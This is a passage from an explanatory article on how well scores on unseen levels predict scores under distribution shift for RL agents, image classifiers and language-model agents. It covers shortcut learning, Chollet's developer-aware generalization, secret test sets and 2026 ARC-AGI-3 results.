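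| Game | Fixed difficulty, generated | Rising difficulty, generated | Fixed difficulty, human | Rising difficulty, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelda | 4.38 | 4.51 | 1.39 | 2.41 |
| Solarfox | 32.43 | 21.40 | 28.39 | 17.30 |
| Boulderdash | 8.32 | 4.86 | 6.97 | 1.77 |
| Frogs | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |

In three games, the method that did better on generated levels also did better on human levels, and in Frogs both scored 0 on the human levels. The agreement is unsurprising in Solarfox and Boulderdash, where the rising-difficulty agents never reached the hardest levels in training and so were poorly prepared for both tests. In Zelda, the methods were almost tied on generated levels but a point apart on human ones.

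A method can also improve on one test without improving on the other. Between 60 million and 100 million steps, the fixed-difficulty Zelda agents' score on generated levels rose from 3.56 to 4.38, while their average on the human levels fell slightly, from 1.50 to 1.39.

Methods with similar scores can still differ on other levels, whether those scores are high or low. In robot navigation, the curriculum methods of Rutherford and colleagues each solved the vast majority of the sampled levels and had similar averages. On the hand-designed levels, SFL was ahead, matched only by an idealised method that used the true success rates on solvable levels. A lead on one test can also disappear on an easier one. In MiniGrid, SFL led on the worst sampled levels when the limit was 60 walls, but not when it was 30.

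Two other studies described earlier each contain one reversal in ranking. Five of the six pairs among Liu and Chen's four methods have the same order on random and hand-designed mazes, and the pair that swaps was only 0.1 points apart on the random ones. A random ordering of four methods would preserve at least five pairs one time in six, so this is weak evidence that one ranking predicts the other. In the control tasks of Packer and colleagues, EPOpt with PPO beat A2C by 8 points on interpolation but lost to it by 5 on extrapolation.

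On balance, these comparisons suggest agreement, but the evidence is weak. Most include only a few methods, and in several the scores are so close to the minimum or maximum that a real difference could not show.

### Robots and language-model agents

Recent studies of robot policies are less encouraging, although many of these policies learn by imitation instead of reinforcement. *RoboColosseum* (2026) ranked five policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements, before and after training them for the particular task. In three comparisons, 4, 3 and 6 of the 10 pairs of policies kept their order, while a random ordering would preserve 5 on average. This is only indirect evidence about a shift in levels, because the extra training changed the policies as well as the test conditions.

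A high correlation can also depend on a single policy. *AnyRank* (2026) compared earlier estimates of robot policies' performance with their real progress on tasks. The overall correlation was high, but one policy was an outlier, and the estimates did not rank the others well.

Scores near zero are a problem here too. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), all policies had low success rates with new objects, which made them hard to tell apart. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) tried to predict the ranking of robot policies from their errors on recorded data. The correlations were relatively low for new backgrounds and unseen tasks, because many policies almost never succeeded.

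For agents built on language models, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six benchmarks. It also discusses public and private tests of planning. The rankings of 20 teams on the two tests correlated, although private scores averaged 11.3 points lower than public ones. On a second track with 13 entries, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from about −0.64 to 0.45, which is compatible with anything from a strong reversal to moderate agreement.

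### Accuracy on the line

Image classification has much better evidence, because researchers can easily train and test thousands of classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out images from the training distribution against its accuracy on images from a different distribution, such as photographs from new wildlife cameras or satellite pictures from later years.

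The points often lay close to a straight line after a rescaling that stretches out accuracies near 0 and 1:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on q) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on p) + b.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and a and b depend on the two datasets. If a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, a model with 90% accuracy on p has about 78% on q, and one with 95% has about 87%. Both models do worse on q, but the one that is better on p is still better on q, by a predictable amount.

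For nine of the ten pairs of datasets that Miller and colleagues list, the line explains at least 94% of the variation between models. Older methods such as nearest neighbours fall on the same lines as neural networks, and changing the training time or the amount of training data moves a model along the line. This pattern is far more regular than the total variation bound requires.

If agents behaved like this, a researcher could test a few of them on both p and q, fit a line, and predict the other agents' scores on q from their scores on unseen seeds alone. Each new shift would need its own line. But no published study appears to have fitted such lines across a large and varied population of reinforcement learning agents. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) predicts how well agents generalize, but from their network weights instead of their scores. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94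 with the measured values in Minigrid and 0.42 in CoinRun, which is below the paper's threshold of 0.5 for a useful signal.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the line. In Camelyon17, a model has to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was not in its training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Scores also followed the line less closely under some artificial changes, such as random noise added to images.

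In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) repeatedly retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks on Camelyon17, for between 1 and 10 passes through the data. For most of the networks, longer retraining tended to raise accuracy on familiar hospitals and lower it on the new one. This trend disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the models retrained for 10 passes, which had similar accuracy on familiar hospitals but varied in accuracy on the new one. They argue that earlier studies missed such trends by sampling too narrow a range of models. They also found inverse correlations in four of five other datasets.

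Wrong training labels can also reverse the correlation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used pictures of digits whose colours partly predicted the label. When some training labels were wrong and the models fitted all of them, models with higher accuracy on the training distribution had lower accuracy after the shift. The correlation was positive, as usual, when the labels were correct or training stopped early.

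Across models, ordinary test accuracy can also correlate positively with accuracy on a shifted test set as a whole but negatively with accuracy on a subset of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched test sets for such subsets. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all the images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, about 77% of the total.

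They checked their subsets on models that they had not used in the search, which guards against finding such subsets by chance. Subsets chosen at random kept the positive correlation. The subsets they found varied a lot in size. In a set of sketches, the largest subset with a clear negative correlation had only 6% of the images.

Comparing different models' answers can partly test whether scores on the original data predict scores on new data, even without correct answers for the new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer. When their agreement on new data rises linearly with their agreement on the original data, their accuracy usually does too, with about the same slope and intercept. The paper does not claim that this always holds.

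### Why shortcuts break the correlation

A simple model of the toy game shows how shortcuts can produce several of these patterns. Suppose an agent has a general skill s, the probability that it gets around the walls in time, and relies on a shortcut in a share h of levels. The shortcut always leads to the exit on p and never does on q. Then

J_p = s and J_q = s(1 − h).

If all agents have the same h, their scores on p and q have a perfect positive correlation, even when every agent relies heavily on the shortcut. For example, with h = 0.8, agents that score 0.50 and 0.90 on p score 0.10 and 0.18 on q.

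If the agents have the same skill but differ in h, they have the same p but different q. The corner game of Abdel Sadek and colleagues came close to this case when 1% of levels were distinguishing, because agents from ordinary and regret-based training both did well on the other levels but learned different goals.

If the shortcut also makes agents more successful on p, agents that score higher on p can score lower on q. Let s = 0.8 + 0.1h. An agent that never uses the shortcut scores 0.80 on both distributions, while one that always uses it scores 0.90 on p and 0 on q. Teney and colleagues give the example of a background that appears with one class in training and another in the test, so a model that relies on it does better on the first distribution and worse on the second. The Pong agents may be a case of this in reinforcement learning, since DQN outscored IMPALA in the original game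 but did far worse against the lazy opponent.

A strong correlation can therefore mean that the shortcut still worked on the test. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this argument about image and text datasets in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that the strong correlation, known as accuracy on the line, disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the datasets they checked still showed it, which suggests that these datasets are poor tests for shortcuts.

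Scores on unseen seeds and scores under a shift can rise together even when the shift disturbs the shortcut. In CoinRun with moved coins, an agent that ignores the coin and runs right hits more coins by accident if it survives longer. Among such agents, those that score higher on ordinary levels would therefore probably also score higher on levels with moved coins.

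## New to the agent or new to its developers

The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues had never seen a coin in the middle of a level, but the researchers who moved the coin there knew exactly what they were changing. Since their paper appeared in 2022, anyone has been able to build a training generator that moves the coin. An agent trained on its levels would probably pass the test, but only because its designers had read about the problem, not because it copes well with unexpected changes.

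In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) calls the ability to handle situations new to the system "system-centric generalization", and the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developers "developer-aware generalization". The second definition treats the developers as part of the system, so anything they knew and built in counts as prior experience.

Chollet's concern with developers comes from intelligence tests. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved the kind of geometric puzzles used in these tests. Developers who know the puzzles in advance can work out the solution themselves and write it into the code, in which case the developers have passed the test rather than the program.

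Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalization:

- With no generalization, nothing is uncertain. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible continuation is an example.
- Local generalization means handling new points from a known distribution, given a dense enough sample of it. An image classifier that tells new cats from new dogs does this.
- Broad generalization means handling a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including situations the developers could not foresee. Chollet's example is a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen.
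- Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet knew of no examples except humans and possibly other intelligent species.

### Where held-out seeds fall

Chollet classes tests on unseen levels of CoinRun and Obstacle Tower as tests of local generalization, because the levels are new samples from a known distribution. Developers also have the level generators, so they can produce as much training data as they like.

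Chollet's verdict agrees with the argument that unseen seeds are not a distribution shift, but it makes sense only if a "situation" is a kind of level and not a single layout. Seed 5,000,000 of the toy generator probably gives a layout that no person has ever looked at, so the layout itself is new to both the agent and its developers. It is therefore best to describe a test by both how different its levels are and who knew about the difference beforehand. In Obstacle Tower, for example, the Industrial theme was outside the agents' training distribution, but the researchers already knew about it.

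Local generalization also assumes a dense sample, but the Procgen protocol deliberately keeps the sample sparse by training agents on only a few hundred levels. Chollet argues that with unlimited levels, even a lookup table that copies the action from the most similar known situation could master any video game. That works only if similar situations call for the same action, and in the toy game, a single extra wall can block a corridor and reverse the best first move. A test can therefore be local in Chollet's sense and still require an agent to learn a good deal.

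### How a published test stops being new

Suppose someone publishes the blue-key version of the toy game. A developer sees an agent fail on it, converts all the images to greyscale, and trains a new agent on red keys only. Success on blue keys rises from 0 to 98%. The new agent has never trained on a blue key, so the result is still zero-shot, and testing on any number of new blue-key levels would confirm it. But the developer chose greyscale because of this test, and the score doesn't show how the agent would handle a key of an unfamiliar shape.

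Ordinary overfitting to a test set is a different problem. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a method on the same 100 levels from q, and each version would really solve 50% of levels from q. If their successes are independent, the best version will typically score about 59% by luck, and a fresh set of levels would bring it back to about 50%. More generally, if K policies are fixed before anyone draws the n test levels, then with 95% probability every score is within

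±√(ln(40K) / 2n)

of the true value. For 1,000 levels, this is ±0.043 for one policy and ±0.073 for a thousand. A large test set can therefore withstand a lot of selection, although the guarantee no longer holds if developers design later policies after seeing earlier scores.

More levels from q do not help when developers have designed a method to suit q itself. The tester has correctly measured a high J_q, but this is not evidence about changes that nobody prepared for.

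The hand-designed mazes used to test curriculum methods may be new to the agent but not to its developers. Researchers have reported results on Labyrinth and similar mazes since 2020, so the designers of every later method could see which ideas worked there. Readers cannot tell from the scores alone how much of the improvement since then depends on that knowledge.

### Games hidden from the entrants

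An obvious remedy is to keep the test secret. Chollet names two competitions that did this, the Animal-AI Olympics and the video game competition GVGAI. Both tested agents on tasks or games they had not seen, to measure general abilities rather than skill at one game.

The four secret games in the 2020 Procgen competition were Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone. Mohanty and colleagues explain that entrants submitted training code and could not include trained agents. The organisers ran the code on each game, then tested the resulting agent on 1,000 random levels of the same game. In the generalization track, the agent had already trained on 200 levels of the secret game, so the game was unfamiliar only to the developers, and the agent faced an ordinary test on unseen seeds. The competition thus measured whether a learning method developed on 16 public games would also work on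 others, not how agents perform under a distribution shift.

The secret games made up only a fifth of the final score. The winning average of 0.608 could in principle come from 0.76 on the public games and 0 on the secret ones, so the average alone is weak evidence of how well the winner did on the secret games.

A secret test can also become less secret as people use it. In the first full round, the total score combined Caterpillar with three public games. An entrant who knew the total could measure their scores on the public games, work out the Caterpillar score by subtraction, and submit a revised version. Caterpillar was still one of the four secret games in the final.

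### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on secret games that they haven't been trained on. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, announced it on 25 March 2026. Chollet (2026) describes it as a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The games use no language and require only basic knowledge that Chollet considers close to innate in people. In testing, people could solve all of the games.

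Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe the format and scoring of ARC-AGI-3 in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. At each step, the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and a list of legal actions. The score compares how many actions the agent uses on each level with how many people use when playing for the first time. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public.

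The table shows how quickly scores rose in 2026. Some of the games are public, but the scores from March to September are for "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize does not publish. The March and July scores come from Zeng and colleagues, the May scores from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the September scores from ARC Prize's report on Astra. The December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news article about results released on 4 December.

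| Reported in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's own setup | With a provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

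The last column is for models that can use their provider's own system for tracking earlier reasoning. With ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the company had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without changing the model. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning, and the other let it condense long histories. Scores are therefore comparable only within a column.

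With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so brute force doesn't explain the highest scores.

Scores on the public games are harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues built software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this software, compared with 13.33% in ARC Prize's setup. The software may well be that good, but its designers could play those games while building it. A score on the secret games would have shown how much that access mattered.

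Familiarity can help a model a lot. The blog post *arc agi arcade*, from the software company Agno, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on ARC-AGI-3 games with no prior notes and 96.42 with notes from another model about what that model had learned.

ARC Prize says that agents cannot memorise the games because some of them are hidden. Hiding games prevents developers from preparing for those particular games, but does not make them very different from the public ones. The public games reveal the format, and if the designers make both sets in the same way, the hidden games are new samples from the same distribution. The argument about unseen rules also applies here, with human designers in place of a program. ARC Prize also acknowledges that all the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. Within short puzzle games, though, the latest scores are good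 evidence of what Chollet calls broad generalization, because the developers could not know the rules their models would have to discover.

ARC-AGI-2, an older test in the series, consists of visual puzzles, with a private set for scoring entries to an annual competition. Entrants could not see the private puzzles, but they knew the format and could generate training data for puzzles of the same general kind. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry of 2025, which scored 24.03%, relied heavily on synthetic data.

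### When nobody can describe the training distribution

In the Procgen experiments, p is what the generator produces with given settings. For the models in the ARC-AGI-3 table, p has no such description. A language model first trains on an enormous amount of text, and its developers then usually train it further on tasks they may not disclose. An outside tester therefore cannot calculate how far q is from p, or even establish that a test task was missing from training.

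Occasionally some of a model's training data is known. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's announcement that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, on which GPT-4o had scored 5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, so the format was not new to it. In other cases, a model's answers hint at what it was trained on. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of an ARC Prize analysis, says that models used the correct colour code for the puzzles without being told it. This suggests that they had trained on ARC data, but not that they had seen the private puzzles.

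Dates can provide firmer evidence. If developers fixed a model's weights before anyone wrote the test, the model cannot have trained on it, although it may have trained on something very similar.

Researchers can also study a further stage of training whose tasks are known. They test the model before and after this stage, both on the kinds of task it included and on other kinds. What the model already knew affects its scores both before and after, so the change in score mostly reflects the new training.

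### Training language models on generated tasks

Researchers increasingly use generated tasks for this further stage. Reasoning Gym and RLVE, for example, provide programs that produce puzzles and math problems of adjustable difficulty and check the answers automatically. Other projects generate tasks for agents that use software tools.

In *Rollout-Time Intervention*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) used Claw-Eval, a varied collection of realistic agent tasks. They picked 20 that the base model rarely solved and made eight variants of each, keeping the tools, structure and grading but replacing details such as names, dates, numbers and documents. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on these 160 variants, then tested it on the 20 original tasks and the collection's other 179 text-only tasks.

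They compared GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for language models, with their own method, RTI. In RTI, when every attempt at a training task fails, copies of the model that can see the grading criteria correct the agent's critical mistakes, and the agent learns from the corrected attempt. The table shows success rates on a single attempt.

| Test tasks | Base model | GRPO | RTI | Gain from RTI |
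|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks behind the training data | 26.25% | 52.50% | 85.00% | 58.75 points |
| 179 other tasks | 54.34% | 56.56% | 62.92% | 8.58 points |

The paper labels the 20 tasks in-distribution and the 179 out-of-distribution. The gain is almost seven times as large on the 20, but Chen, Ding and colleagues say this is not evidence of weaker transfer. They chose the 20 because the base model failed on them, while it already solved more than half of the others. They also say some of the 179 are impossible or graded unreliably, and that the trained model can hardly score any higher on the rest.

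Their point about selection is fair, but it does not explain the whole difference. RTI eliminated about 80% of the base model's failures on the 20 tasks and about 19% on the 179. The claim about a ceiling also conflicts with another result in the paper. The researchers measured how often the trained model succeeded at least once in one, two, three and four attempts at the 179 tasks, and these four rates average 70.73%. Since the rate for one attempt is 62.92%, the rate for four must be at least 73%. The model's success rate on these tasks is therefore at least 10 percentage points higher with four attempts than with one.

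On the 179 tasks, training seems to have improved the model's reliability more than it extended the range of tasks it could solve. The average rate of succeeding at least once rose by 5.6 points, while the average rate of succeeding on every attempt rose by 10.9. The researchers could measure transfer more fairly by screening the 179 tasks in the same way as the 20 and reporting the gain on those that pass.

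### Several meanings of "out-of-distribution"

In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve a series of tasks in one environment and write notes for themselves between tasks. In one of their games, the agent crosses a grid with holes using four buttons, A to D. Each environment randomly assigns the buttons to the four directions, so the agent has to try them to learn which way each one moves it. Training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 18% to 45% on the first task in an environment, and from 28% to 76% on the fourth, when the model could use its notes.

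The paper uses "out-of-distribution" for three kinds of test:

- The same game with larger maps and series of eight tasks instead of four. This is extrapolation on named parameters.
- Games that were absent from training, such as one about combining elements according to hidden recipes. These come from a different generator.
- Repeated attempts at one task in place of a series of different tasks. This changes how the agent meets the tasks, and not necessarily the tasks themselves.

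The model improved on all three, but the results for unseen games need careful interpretation. In one of these games, which simulates a computer terminal, the model scored higher than before training but did no better on later tasks in a series than on earlier ones. Its notes therefore did not seem to help from task to task, probably because the tasks were largely unrelated. Chen, Shi and colleagues say that the cause of the improvement needs further investigation.

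Whether a game counts as unseen also depends on the training run. In a second experiment, the researchers trained on both the button game and the recipe game, so the recipe game was no longer a new domain. They also trained a larger model that matched the much stronger Qwen3.8-Max, but its "out-of-distribution" tests used new settings of the three domains it had trained on. Those tests differ much less from the training data than a computer terminal differs from a grid game.

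The Claw-Eval tasks fall in between, because the 179 tasks belong to untrained families but come from the same benchmark as the 20. In both papers, the developers had chosen or built the tests, so none of these results measures developer-aware generalization. A paper that reports an out-of-distribution score should therefore also report what changed and whether the developers knew about the change while developing the method.

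### Comparing scores over time

If newness depends on what developers know, it changes from year to year, which seems to make older and newer scores impossible to compare. The best competition score on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles was 24% in ARC Prize's December 2025 results and, as Faisal reports, 91.25% a year later. But *ARC Prize 2025* notes that all of 2025's winning solutions were open source, so the 2026 entrants could build on them and knew more about how to prepare for these puzzles than the 2025 entrants did.

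If the puzzles and conditions were the same, the two scores can still be compared as measures of success on the test, and the 2026 system solves far more puzzles, however much its developers knew. But the scores alone don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a test that neither team had prepared for.

A tester can find out by writing new tasks and running both systems on them. Suppose the old system scores 20% on both the original test and the new tasks, while the new system scores 80% on the original test and 50% on the new tasks. The new system's lead shrinks from 60 points to 30. Both systems face the same new tasks, so a change in difficulty between the two tests cannot by itself explain why one system does better.

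This requires keeping the old systems and running them under the same conditions as the new ones. Developers will also still know what they have learned about a series of tests in general, so a series needs new formats as well as new tasks. ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just applying known ones. Running the unchanged 2026 models on it would provide this kind of comparison.
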